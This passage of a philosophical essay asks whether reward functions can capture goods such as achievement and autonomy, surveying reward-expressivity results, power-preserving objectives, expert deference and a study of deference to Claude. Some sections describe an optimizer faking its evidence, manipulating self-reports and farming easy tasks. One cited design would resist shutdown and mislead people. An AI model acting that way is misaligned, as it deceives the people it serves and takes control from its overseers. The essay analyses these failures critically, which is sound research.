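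The designer might try to manage without a record by attaching rewards to the machine's actions, for example by deducting points whenever it carries her. This works if the journey is a single step. But suppose it has two legs, from the valley to a hut and from the hut to the summit, and that only walking both legs counts as climbing the mountain. Let w₁ and c₁ be the rewards for walking and being carried on the lower leg, and w₂ and c₂ the rewards on the upper leg. Walking only the lower leg should score the same as being carried all the way:

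w₁ + c₂ = c₁ + c₂, so w₁ = c₁

But then w₁ + w₂ = c₁ + w₂, so walking the whole way scores the same as being carried to the hut and walking from there. No choice of the four numbers gives the right ranking.

The designer could settle for awarding 5 points for each leg she walks. A full climb would then score highest, but the machine would choose a plan that is certain to get her up one leg on foot (5 points) over one with a 40 per cent chance of the full climb and otherwise nothing (an expected 4 points). The designer can avoid this problem by keeping a record of whether the machine has carried her yet.

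### Which tasks a reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that this difficulty is general. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, not on the history before it. They considered three ways for a designer to describe a task: as a set of acceptable ways to behave, a ranking of ways to behave, or a ranking of histories. For each, they showed that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

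One of their examples is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction but must then keep to it. If the state is only the robot's position, the reward for moving east cannot depend on whether the robot was already moving east. The two-leg climb has a similar problem, since the value of walking the upper leg depends on what happened on the lower one.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviour for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also gave an efficient method for finding a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or showing that none exists.

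They left rewards that depend on history to later work. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences between whole histories. If these preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, each history has a score, and the reward for a step can be how much it changes the score. The last step onto the summit would then earn 10 if the woman had walked all the way and nothing otherwise. But calculating the reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

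Bowling and colleagues also identified a fifth axiom that preferences must satisfy for a Markov reward to be enough. Roughly, each step must multiply the difference in value between any two possible futures by a single factor between 0 and 1. Being carried to the hut breaks this rule because it requires two factors: 0 for the difference between walking and riding the rest of the way, which should no longer matter, and 1 for the difference between a good dinner and no dinner, which should matter as much as before.

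A task usually doesn't require a complete memory of the past. A device called a reward machine stores only the parts that affect the reward. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a miner earns 1 for bringing gold to market and 1.1 for bringing platinum, so the reward machine has to store which metal the miner collected. For the climb, it has to store only whether anyone has carried the woman. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) explains that the task becomes an ordinary one again once the learner can observe both its surroundings and the reward machine's memory.

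Rewarding a person's own authorship is technically easy if a short record can capture it. But whether a woman's values are her own could depend on thirty years of conversations, which a short record may not be able to capture. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives and argues that none is both highly expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. In particular, objectives that can assign any score to any history are generally intractable.

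How authorship combines with other goods is also unsettled. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a single Markov reward can replace several separate ones only if the designer accepts a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, it cannot give one good absolute priority over another, maximize whichever good scores lowest, or require a minimum amount of one before counting the rest. Fletcher leaves open whether some goods are necessary for a good life. If they are, a designer would need a different kind of objective. Skalse and Abate point out that algorithms already exist for several such objectives.

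A single number also implies that any two lives are comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward can express only goals whose options are all comparable and commensurable, whereas Raz thinks that many good lives have no common scale. Sen's version of maximization is more permissive, because it requires only that a person choose an option they don't rank below any other. He adds that people often have to choose before they have finished making up their minds. An optimizer built this way could rule out the lift without ranking a life of climbing against a life of music.

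### Keeping to the letter of the objective

Suppose the designer has written the record into the objective, and a capable optimizer now tries to raise the score. It could arrange the climb by booking her time off, choosing a mountain that suits her, persuading her friends to go, and telling her about the trip on a day when she is bored with her job. She would still walk every step, and the record would correctly show that nobody carried her.

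Whether this is a problem depends on which good the entry is for. It does not threaten her achievement if the climb tests her and she knows what she is doing. But if the optimizer also planned the route and chose the departure time, she is in the same position as the woman whose guide made every decision, so the record would need to cover planning as well as walking. A friend who suggests a trip does not reduce her autonomy, but an optimizer that times its suggestion for when she is least able to say no might. Autonomy therefore needs its own entry and record, and on Enoch's account that record would have to include why she agreed as well as the fact that she did.

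A worse possibility is that the optimizer fakes the record. In the decision problem, the designer stipulated which state the climber was in. A real machine needs evidence, perhaps from cameras, a log of its own actions or her own report, and changing that evidence may be easier than getting her up the mountain. Any objective that relies on measurement has this weakness, but it is particularly serious here because anyone can see whether she is on the summit, while checking how she got there depends on evidence left after the climb.

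The climber's own report is not a reliable check. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people's sense of control can differ from their actual control, and that AI systems could increasingly cause people's actions while people still believe they are the cause. For instance, a motorized walking frame that gradually took more of the climber's weight might convince her that she was getting stronger. An optimizer rewarded whenever she sincerely says "I did it myself" would score well by building that frame.

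The optimizer could also raise the score by multiplying easy episodes. Suppose that climbing a mountain counts for 10 and climbing a small hill counts for 1. If an attempt on the mountain takes her a month and has a 60 per cent chance of success, its expected score is 6, while climbing a hill every day that month scores 30. She would do all the walking herself but never attempt the mountain. The optimizer might even create problems for her to solve, for example by loosening her bicycle chain so that she can fix it.

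Abel and Ho (2026) discuss a similar case in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, in which a runner training for a marathon is rewarded for beating the previous day's time. The best way to collect rewards is to improve, get slower and improve again. They cite a classic result on how to prevent this, which in the runner's case means penalizing every loss of speed as well as rewarding every gain, so that getting slower and then returning to the same speed earns nothing overall.

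The designer could apply the same idea to climbing by scoring only the hardest route the woman has ever climbed by herself. Each climb would add only as much as it improved on that record, so climbing the same hill again would add nothing. This stops the optimizer from raising the score with repeated easy climbs, but it gives no credit to someone who happily climbs the same mountain every summer, and it pushes everyone else towards harder and more dangerous routes. A compromise would count repeated climbs at a declining rate. The designer would then have to decide how fast the value declines, which the list of goods doesn't specify.

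None of these tests shows that authorship can't be part of an objective. The arranged climb and the daily hills show that the entry needs more detail, which a designer can add. The faked record is a harder problem because adding detail gives the optimizer more evidence to fake.

### Two identical climbs

Two women climb the same mountain in the same way. A machine follows only the second, out of sight, and would carry her to the summit if she sat down, whatever she said. She never sits down, so the machine does nothing, and accurate records of the two climbs would be identical.

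As with the $250 gift, the second woman's achievement is intact, but she had no control over where she ended up. A condition on what actually happened is therefore enough for achievement, but not for autonomy if autonomy includes that kind of control.

Skalse and Abate call tasks of this general type "modal", meaning that the score depends on what could have happened as well as on what did. Their example is an instruction that a machine should always be able to return to where it started. The machine never has to go back, so nobody can tell from its path alone whether it has obeyed. They proved that for any modal task in one known environment, there is an ordinary reward that ranks behaviour the same way. For the instruction about returning, the designer could list every place from which the machine can't return and penalize it for entering any of them. But no single ordinary reward works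 in every environment, unless the modal part of the task makes no real difference. A designer who wants an optimizer to protect people's control in unfamiliar situations therefore can't do it by listing events to reward.

Even the modal rewards that Skalse and Abate define do not quite cover the second climber's case. These rewards depend on what the environment makes possible, but what would have happened if she had sat down depends on the optimizer's plans. An objective that counts her control as a good has to assess those plans, including the parts the optimizer never carries out.

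### Measuring what people are able to do

Mitelut and colleagues made an early case for giving agency a separate place in the objective. By agency they mean, roughly, people's power to control their present and future goals. They argue that a system that tries only to satisfy people's intentions will tend to change those intentions, because a person with few and predictable wants is easier to satisfy. The optimizer that replaced a love of climbing with a love of puzzles did this. In their simulations, simple learning agents took recommendations from a truthful, non-coercive AI system. The system could change the agents' goals drastically even when its influence on their values was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

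The simulated agents were very simple, so the simulations show that the process is possible, not that it is likely in people. Mitelut and colleagues also suggest that a system that could predict someone's choices well enough, perhaps more than 30 per cent of the time, would pre-empt that person's agency. This seems wrong, since a friend who can usually guess what you will order for lunch has not taken the decision from you. Their main proposal, which does not depend on this claim, is that designers should evaluate effects on agency separately from reward and penalize losses of agency. If agency were one item in a weighted sum, enough pleasure could always outweigh its loss. And if the separate evaluation sets a minimum level of agency, Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that no single Markov reward can generally reproduce it.

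Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, provide a formula for something close to agency, which they call power. Their machine does not try to find out what a person wants. It considers a wide range of goals that she might have, where a goal is a set of states of the world in which she would have what she wanted. For each goal g, it estimates her capability C(g), which is the probability that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, reduced somewhat if reaching it would take a long time. The estimate takes into account how people actually behave and what the machine itself would do. Her power is then

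I = log₂ (C(g₁)² + C(g₂)² + … + C(gₙ)²)

and the unit is the bit. If she can reach any of eight goals for sure, the sum is 8 and she has 3 bits of power. If she has only an even chance of reaching whichever one she tries for, each term is ¼, the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit. If one of the eight comes about at random whatever she does, the sum is ⅛ and her power is −3 bits.

The squares make reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham show that their axioms allow any exponent above 1, and give reasons for choosing 2. The logarithm allows power in unconnected parts of life to be added together. For example, someone who can choose freely among four jobs (2 bits) and, independently, between two cities (1 bit) has eight combinations, or 3 bits.

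Under the formula, offering a person more options can reduce her power, because people make more mistakes when they choose from long menus. Suppose a woman is nine times as likely to pick the option she wants as to pick any particular other one. With two options she gets what she wants 90 per cent of the time, and her power is 0.7 bits. With eight she succeeds 56 per cent of the time but has more to choose from, and her power is 1.3 bits. With a hundred she succeeds only 8 per cent of the time, and her power falls to −0.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham's result implies that eight is the best number for her, and that someone who chose more accurately should get a longer menu.

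This measure can distinguish the two climbers. We consider only two goals, being on the summit at nightfall and being in the valley at nightfall, and ignore the reduction for delay. If a machine will carry the woman to the summit whatever she does, she can reach only one of the two goals, so she has zero bits of power. If there is no machine, she can certainly stay in the valley and has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the summit, which gives her log₂ (1 + 0.36), or 0.44 bits.

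But a lift that comes when she calls it gives her a full bit, since she can then be sure of reaching either goal. The measure counts a goal she reaches by giving orders the same as one she reaches by her own efforts. Heitzig and Potham regard obedience as an advantage of their approach. They expect their machine to follow instructions, commit itself in advance so that people know what it will do, and ask for confirmation when an order might be a mistake. In one example, where people make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, it asks once before acting. They also describe a machine that labels buttons with different plans and carries out whichever one the person presses. Nozick's result machine with eight reliable buttons, one of which produces a finished novel, would give its owner 3 bits of power even if she never wrote a word.

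An appendix to the paper suggests a partial remedy. In one variant of the measure, a goal can be a whole course of events instead of a final state, so reaching the summit on foot and reaching it by lift can be separate goals. The table compares the two ways of counting, assuming that training raises her chance of climbing the mountain from 60 to 90 per cent.

| What the machine does | Power if the goals are summit and valley | Power if the goals are summit on foot, summit by lift and valley |
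|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 bits | 0.44 bits |
| Always carries her up | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Trains her | 0.86 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Carries her up if she asks | 1 bit | 1.24 bits |
| Trains her, and carries her up if she asks | 1 bit | 1.49 bits |

Once there is a lift, training her adds to her measured power only if the measure counts how she reaches the final state as well as the state itself. The machine then has a reason to train her as well as to offer the lift, so Sen's distinction matters for measures of power as well as for lists of goods. But both columns treat power as an ability, which stays the same if she takes the lift every day and never climbs anything. The measure can therefore protect her opportunity to climb, but it does not reward the machine when she uses it.

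Heitzig and Potham admit several side effects. People may come to depend on the machine, since its reliable help counts as part of their power. A designer could discourage this by making the machine assume that it might break down at any time, which would give it a reason to teach people to manage without it. The machine might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs would help them to coordinate. It might gain more power for itself than it gives to others, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It would usually prevent people from destroying it, because they would lose its help permanently. In one numerical example, it leaves its pause button working only if the chance that someone will press it at any given step is below about 1 in 11. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they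 increase people's total power as the formula measures it. This defence is weak if the formula leaves out something important. Heitzig and Potham expect it to miss some aspects of power, so they recommend that the machine not pursue the measure too single-mindedly.

The result also depends on how the designer counts goals. If the designer splits "on the summit" into sixty goals, one for each minute she might arrive, mountaineering will outweigh most of the rest of her life. Treating every possible state or course of events as a goal avoids choosing a list by hand, but the count then depends on how finely the machine's model of the world divides things up. So far the measure is supported by proofs about small, stylized situations, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find its faults.

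They also suggest using power as a limit instead of a target. The machine would help people with whatever they wanted, as long as it predicted no fall in their long-term power. The climber could still call the lift every time, but the machine could not let the path fall into ruin as a result.

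## The view that decisions can be handed to a better-informed decider

Some philosophers think a person might lose nothing that matters by handing her decisions to someone who would make them better. A woman who calls the lift every day still decides when to call it, but she could hand over that decision too, along with her choices about work, money and marriage.

### Experts who know one's values

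In *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010), Mikhail Valdman considers a person who entrusts her decisions to experts who know her values. He argues that she need not lose anything of intrinsic value. Most of the usual reasons for refusing such an arrangement do not apply here. The experts work from her idea of a good life instead of imposing their own, and they do not trick her, because she has asked for their help. They are also better than she is at working out which job or city would suit her values, so she ends up living closer to those values than she would have on her own.

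In Enoch's terms, she gains in non-alienation and gives up some sovereignty, though she keeps the final say over whether to employ the experts. Her achievements may be largely unaffected, since she still has to climb the mountain the experts pick. Anyone who thinks she has lost something must therefore believe that making the particular decisions is good in itself.

People often defend the claim that autonomy has value apart from well-being by saying that we would refuse to hand our decisions to a better-informed decider. The philosopher Jukka Varelius doubts that we would. He imagines a woman who has failed to find either a suitable husband or a satisfying career, and who knows of studies showing that people are happier in marriages and jobs that experts chose for them. Varelius thinks she would welcome the experts' help. But suppose she refuses it. Her two marriages end in divorce, she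 comes to hate her work, and she starts drinking. When a friend asks whether she can find anything of value in her life, she answers that at least she brought about the disaster herself. Varelius says that we could only take this as a bitter joke, whereas it would be a serious answer if autonomy had value apart from well-being.

The joke shows that autonomy is poor compensation for misery, but not that it is worthless, since a good may add something to a life that is going well and do little for one that is going badly. Varelius also assumes, for the sake of argument, that choosing for oneself does not itself add to well-being, an assumption that a list theorist such as Hooker would reject.

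Varelius adds a second woman, who is already happy with her fiancé and job but whom experts could make slightly happier. If she refuses, he says, it may be because she is attached to this man and this job, or because she doubts that the experts know her better than she knows herself. He would refuse to hand over his own important choices, but only because he doubts that others would choose well for him. This explanation is plausible and weakens any argument that relies on people's refusals. A fairer test would compare a pair of lives like Hooker's, in which two women have equally good marriages and careers, but one chose hers and experts chose the other's.

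Varelius also argues that handing over decisions can be an exercise of autonomy. A patient who agrees to an operation does not choose each cut, but she is still autonomous with respect to the operation, especially if she can withdraw her consent. The comparison is convincing where decisions are only means to a result, as the cuts are, but the dispute is over whether choosing a husband is only a means to having a good one. The right to withdraw may also become less useful over time. After twenty years of letting experts decide everything, a woman might still be free to dismiss them but unable to judge whether she should.

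In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) argues that interfering with people's choices can be justified because they so often defeat their own aims. Americans eat too much, borrow too much and save too little, although they have heard the warnings. About 20 per cent of American adults smoked when she was writing, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't. If a man is about to drink anti-freeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and he won't listen, she would grab his arm. She thinks many ordinary choices are like his. We already accept interference in the case of prescription medicines, where a doctor has to approve our choice because most of us could not properly assess the evidence. Conly finds no natural line between acceptable and unacceptable interference, so she would weigh the advantages and disadvantages in each case.

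Conly defends laws that force people to act in their own interests, whereas Valdman's client hands over decisions voluntarily. But if people choose as badly as she says, handing them over looks more reasonable. *Expert Paternalism* adds that people often fail to learn from their mistakes, which casts doubt on Mill's view that judgement improves with use. This evidence shows that deciding for oneself can leave people worse off. It doesn't show that doing so has no value, and Conly claims only that autonomy is not valuable enough to make up for the harm.

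She also says her argument would not justify giving one group power over the rest, because everyone shares the same weaknesses in reasoning. That reason would not apply to a machine without those weaknesses.

### Raz's test for authority

Raz's theory of authority gives a test for when to defer. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he says that someone normally has authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. This test does not depend on your preferences, unlike the idea in *Deference and Delegation* that you should defer to someone when you would prefer them to decide for you. Whether someone has authority can also vary with the person and the subject. For example, Raz says that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety even if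 most people are.

Raz also holds that an authority's directive should replace the person's own assessment of the reasons, not be weighed alongside it. To see why, suppose a woman faces 100 decisions, each between two options. She would pick the better option in 70 of them and her adviser would in 90, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in about 34 decisions, and the adviser will be right in 27 of those. If she always follows the adviser, she gets 90 decisions right. If she overrules the adviser in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 80 right. So unless she can tell which disagreements are the adviser's mistakes, second-guessing makes her results worse.

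In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz adds the condition that authority is legitimate only in matters where it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. Suppose the better option in each of the 100 decisions is worth 10 points more than the worse one. Following the adviser then gains the woman an average of 2 points per decision. If deciding for herself is worth more than that, she should decide. Even a perfect adviser would gain her only 3 points, because she already chooses correctly 70 per cent of the time. Her error rate therefore limits what she can gain from better choices among the same options. But a very capable optimizer might also find options she would never have thought of, and her error rate does not limit the gain from those.

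Raz's condition does not settle which matters are more important to decide for oneself. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, focuses on moral beliefs but suggests a similar presumption against deferring about whom to marry, whether to have chemotherapy, and even how to spend a free afternoon. He compares this to a parent's reason to raise her own children even if somebody else would do it better and the children are somewhat worse off as a result. Other reasons can outweigh the presumption, most clearly when a person has to act, the stakes are high and someone else is better placed to judge.

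The decision whether to have chemotherapy seems to meet all three conditions, but it is one of Knutzen's examples of a decision that people should make for themselves. Perhaps the difference is who bears the risk. His clearest cases for deferring involve possible harm to someone else, such as deciding whether to turn off a coma patient's life support.

The decision about chemotherapy also involves two questions. An oncologist knows better than the patient how many months the treatment is likely to add. Whether those months are worth the nausea depends on what the patient cares about. If Raz's exception covers only the second kind of question, it leaves most everyday decisions to experts, because they are about means, but it leaves many of the decisions that shape a person's life to that person.

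People may not be entitled to hand over some decisions. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that when judges or doctors leave high-stakes decisions to AI, they risk degrading their own dignity and that of the people concerned, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. This objection depends on what a judge owes a defendant, so it does not apply to a woman who lets experts choose her career.

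### Advice and obedience

Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, argues that some deference amounts to being ruled by another person. His main example, taken from Thomas Hill, is a wife who gladly wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to another city for his job. Garnett stipulates that nobody forces her and that serving her husband may express her deepest values. On a theory where all that matters is whether her values are her own, nothing is wrong with her deference.

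In Garnett's view, the wife's autonomy suffers because she treats the fact that her husband wants something done as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. A robber's threat gives his victim the same kind of reason to do whatever he demands, whether that is handing over her purse or standing on one leg. The wife gives her husband's wishes this weight even though he doesn't threaten her.

She may still have chosen this life autonomously, just as a volunteer soldier chooses to live under orders. Garnett says she has second-order but not first-order autonomy. He also describes a young man who dreams of being an architect but takes over the family farm because his father wants him to. The son freely chose to obey, but his father chose his career. Garnett compares him to a ghost-writer working from someone else's plot, and concludes that a fully self-authored life requires both kinds of autonomy.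 This is a good reply to Varelius, because a free decision to obey does not make the later decisions one's own. Garnett accepts that some deferential lives may still be better overall than some independent ones.

Garnett's argument applies less clearly to Valdman's experts, because he distinguishes deferring to someone's will from deferring to their expertise. Suppose a patient discovers that her doctor has a grudge against her and has recommended a harmful drug, while privately believing that a different one would be best. If she still defers to the doctor's expertise, she will take the second drug, because she is following the doctor's judgement rather than the doctor's wishes. Valdman's client likewise follows the experts' judgement about what suits her values. Garnett allows that deferring to judgement can also reduce autonomy, but he offers no theory of when it does.

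So Garnett identifies a condition the client has to keep meeting, though he does not refute Valdman. She must be ready to stop following the experts' instructions if she learns that they no longer reflect an honest judgement of what suits her. Someone who has received good advice for years may lose that readiness and simply do as she is told. Garnett notes that this is hard to detect, even in oneself, because people who obey are often good at finding other reasons for what they do.

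Explanations might help. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) compares two people who make the same choices, only one of whom understands why those choices were right, and argues that this person is more self-determining even if things happen to go well for both. The argument is about governments that rely on computer models nobody can really understand, but it also gives Valdman's client a reason to ask her experts to explain their decisions.

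### Choices with nothing to know

Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that some choices have no right answer for an expert to find. Suppose a woman is choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy, and neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the matter, but it doesn't. Chang concludes that the careers are "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal. Raz and Wall also let people choose for themselves among good lives that have no ranking. Chang adds that when the woman commits herself to one career, she gains a new reason in its favour, which can make it the better one for her.

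If Chang is right, even experts who know everything about the woman's present values cannot know which career is better for her, because neither is better yet. They might predict which one she would commit to, but their prediction would not commit her to it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues similarly that even if an AI could accurately predict which research questions people would decide to pursue, the decision would get its authority from their deliberation. *On the limits of idealized values* likewise argues that people cannot forever aim at the self they would become, and must actively create themselves.

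The experts can still rule out careers that are clearly worse, and they can tell the woman when two options seem to be on a par only because she knows too little about them. They might even pick one of the two careers and leave her to commit to it, as people in some arranged marriages commit to a partner their families chose. If neither option was better beforehand, it is hard to see what she loses by letting them pick. Chang's argument therefore shows that the woman cannot hand over the commitment, but it does not clearly show that she has to pick the career herself.

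Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* takes its title from a joke about teenagers who constantly ask Anthropic's AI what to do, which some people then adopted in earnest. The essay argues that a good life is a practice of self-authorship, not a set of outcomes, so even perfect results leave us undeveloped if we did no work to reach them. Part of the argument is that adolescents develop judgement by making decisions and getting some of them wrong. That is a good reason not to decide everything for them, but a weaker reason not to decide for a sixty-year-old who already has good judgement and wants to hand over decisions. The essay also holds that choosing is itself part of living well, which would apply at any age. Valdman denies this, and the essay asserts it more than it argues for it.

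Two of its other objections do not depend on that claim. The first is that if an AI shapes people's preferences while satisfying them, their satisfaction is poor evidence that their lives are going well. The second is that if too many people follow a single decision rule, society loses the experiments everyone learns from. This second objection is weaker against experts who give clients different advice depending on their values.

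### The cost of refusing advice

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that refusing help can also make people lose control of their lives. He distinguishes agency, roughly the ability to act effectively, from autonomy, or self-rule. As life becomes more complicated, someone who refuses AI advice may become ineffective and eventually lose faith in her ability to act at all, particularly if she competes with people who accept it. Someone who takes the advice may find that the priorities directing her life are less and less her own. Koralus calls this "autocomplete for life". *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a starker choice, in which people either follow a far more intelligent machine and live better, or keep their freedom and give up those benefits.

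Koralus considers the reply, close to Valdman's position, that there is no dilemma because an AI told to improve our well-being in a reasonably liberal way would give us whatever is worth having in agency and autonomy. He tests this reply on nudges, which he sees as an earlier, smaller version of the same idea. Supporters of nudging argue that it is unavoidable, since every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus answers that presentation makes little difference to many choices. He also thinks that an arrangement nobody planned differs from one designed by a government team, as a town that grew gradually differs from a planned one. He fears that large-scale nudging by AI would interfere with how societies learn from many people working things out separately.

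His criticism is strongest against influence that people have not asked for, and Valdman's client asked for hers. But it may still apply to how she came to ask. If the system that offers to run her life also framed the offer, her consent is weaker evidence that she wants this.

Koralus's solution is an AI that asks questions, as Socrates did, and helps people manage complexity while they reach their own conclusions. This seems well suited to choosing a career, but it would be tedious for choosing car insurance, where most people just want a good policy.

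### How people defer in practice

*Decisional autonomy undermines advisees’ judgments of experts in medicine and in life* found that people facing difficult decisions prefer paternalism to full autonomy, both in medicine and in other settings where the adviser knows more. Doctors do not expect this preference. The finding supports Varelius's suspicion that philosophers exaggerate our reluctance to let experts decide for us, although wanting a doctor to make one hard decision is very different from wanting experts to run one's life.

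Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful deference in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's.

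The researchers rated three risks: that Claude might distort a user's beliefs about reality, that the user was handing over moral and other value judgements, and that the user was handing over actions that ought to express their values. In their view, deference disempowers people only if it leads them to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that do not fit their own values. Because they could seldom tell from a transcript what someone valued or did next, they mostly measured the potential for harm.

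| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential from handing over value judgements | 0.01–0.1% |
| Severe potential from handing over actions | 0.01–0.1% |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
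| The same, in conversations about healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

The overall rates are low, but the risk is highest in the personal matters that Knutzen thinks people should settle for themselves. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and apparently sent them with few or no changes. Claude also told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". Other users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. They resemble Garnett's deferential wife more than Valdman's client, because they seem to treat being told to do something as a reason to do it.

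These conversations suggest that people may have trouble recognizing a good decider. They do not test Valdman's claim directly, because his experts know their clients' values, while Claude often knows little about the person it is advising. Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. They also became more common over the period, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not tell why, but suggest that the mix of users giving feedback may have changed.

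Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may show that short-term approval is a poor guide to people's long-term interests, or may reflect a lasting desire to defer. Either way, a company that trained its AI to earn good ratings could end up with a decider that people enjoy obeying, whether or not it decides well.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that people who treat a model's advice as neutral may unknowingly adopt values from its training and its developer's decisions. It also points out that AI advice can improve poor decisions and help people who cannot afford a professional, so the effect of delegating depends on what they would otherwise have done. Sharma and colleagues' rates do not include that comparison, because they count conversations that might have weakened someone's control over their life but not those in which Claude talked someone out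 of a bad decision.

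## The view that self-authored goods are dispensable or overrated

The users who said "it wasn't me" about messages Claude had drafted felt they had lost something by not writing the messages themselves. A sceptic could play down this loss in three ways. Writing one's own messages may be worth nothing beyond the results and pleasure it brings. It may be worth something in itself, but so little that almost any practical benefit outweighs it. Or it may be worth a lot, but other goods could make up for losing it.

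These doubts have different implications for an optimizer's objective. A designer who thinks achievement has no value of its own should remove it from the list of goods, while one who thinks it has little value should give it a small weight. A designer who thinks other goods can make up for its loss need not change anything, because a weighted sum already allows this.

### Whether they have value of their own

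A hedonist can think that climbing mountains is worthwhile, since many climbers enjoy it, but denies that the achievement adds any value beyond the enjoyment. Valdman has a similar doubt about making one's own decisions.

Bramble (2016) argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects what her experiences are like. If success could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, he says, it could benefit her after her death, but it can't. Vincent van Gogh, for example, was lonely, ill and in despair because almost nobody appreciated his paintings, and his enormous success since his death has not made his life a fortunate one.

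This is a good argument about fame, but a weaker one about self-authored goods. Bramble asks why it should matter whether a person is still alive if a good does not depend on her experiences. For achievement, it matters because a person has to be alive to do anything. Van Gogh painted his pictures while he was alive, and other people supplied the fame later. So one can agree that the fame did nothing for him and still think it was good for him to have really painted them, rather than only seeming to.

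Some philosophers limit well-being to experience but not to pleasure. Kraut (2024), in *Two Puzzles*, thinks hedonists are right to limit it to experience. He discusses Aristotle's remark that a virtuous person might sleep through his whole life, which nobody would envy. Theunissen explains that Kraut used to think a good life consists in developing and exercising human powers, but now thinks activity matters only as far as it bears on conscious experience. On this view, a hard climb might be good for the climber even while she hates it, but a perfect imitation of it would be just as good. Aristotle's example doesn't settle the matter, because the sleeper experiences very little and also does nothing.

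*In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein 2000) draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton to explain why doing things ourselves could seem to have value of its own even if it has none. When acting on a desire brings happiness, the desire grows stronger. Eventually people want the thing for itself, and they go on wanting it for a while even if it stops making them happy. Mill noticed, for example, that people first want money for what it buys and then often care more about having it than spending it.

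Silverstein adds Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own pleasure tend to miss it. The desire for happiness therefore keeps disappointing us and weakens, while desires for things like friendship and autonomy keep making us happy and grow stronger. We end up wanting these things more than happiness, even though we came to want them because they made us happy.

Silverstein mainly applies this to our desire to stay in touch with reality, but it applies equally well to doing things ourselves. A child who waits for someone else to tie her shoelaces misses the start of the game. Doing a job oneself has usually been a reliable way to get it done, so people come to value it for its own sake. They would feel uneasy about Nozick's result machine even though it never fails, because they formed their attitudes in a world without such machines.

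Evolution may also explain why people value accomplishment for its own sake. In his survey of objections to Nozick, Bramble reports Roger Crisp's suggestion that Stone Age people who felt this way would have been better hunters. Their companions would have rewarded them with food and status, and we may have inherited their attitude.

An explanation of why we value something does not show that it is worthless. Evolution may explain why people fear cliffs, for example, and cliffs really are dangerous. The Uehiro Centre's *Achievement and the welfare of children* (2009), which defends hedonism, accepts this but says that the evolutionary explanation of why we value achievement should make us examine its value more closely. An explanation does more damage to a belief if it shows that we would have held the belief whether or not it was true. The hedonist's explanation may show this about our belief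 that achievement is valuable, so it weakens Nozick's case, which relied on his own reaction. It does less damage to Bradford's case, because she argues that achievement is valuable on the ground that it exercises the will and reason. A hedonist can still ask why exercising them is good.

Silverstein goes further, arguing that if all our desires trace back to happiness, the best explanation is that only happiness is good in itself. But the origin of a desire need not be its aim. If a teacher got children to love reading by giving them sweets, it wouldn't follow that reading is good only because of the sweets.

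The same kind of explanation applies to pleasure. Animals that enjoyed eating and hated injury were more likely to survive, so we would probably value pleasure and hate pain whether or not they were good and bad in themselves. Bramble, although he is a hedonist, asks which judgements about well-being would escape explanations like Silverstein's and Crisp's. He thinks Silverstein has not said enough to exempt the desire for happiness.

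A hedonist could reply that anyone with toothache can tell that it is bad, however our nerves evolved. Katz (2008) thinks that science could support such judgements by showing that they respond to something real and deep in our biology, or undermine them by showing that they are stories people evolved to share because this helped them cooperate. But even if the hedonist is right about toothache, this shows only that pain is bad, not that nothing except pleasure is good. The second claim needs a further judgement, such as Bramble's about experience, and one could ask where that judgement came from too.

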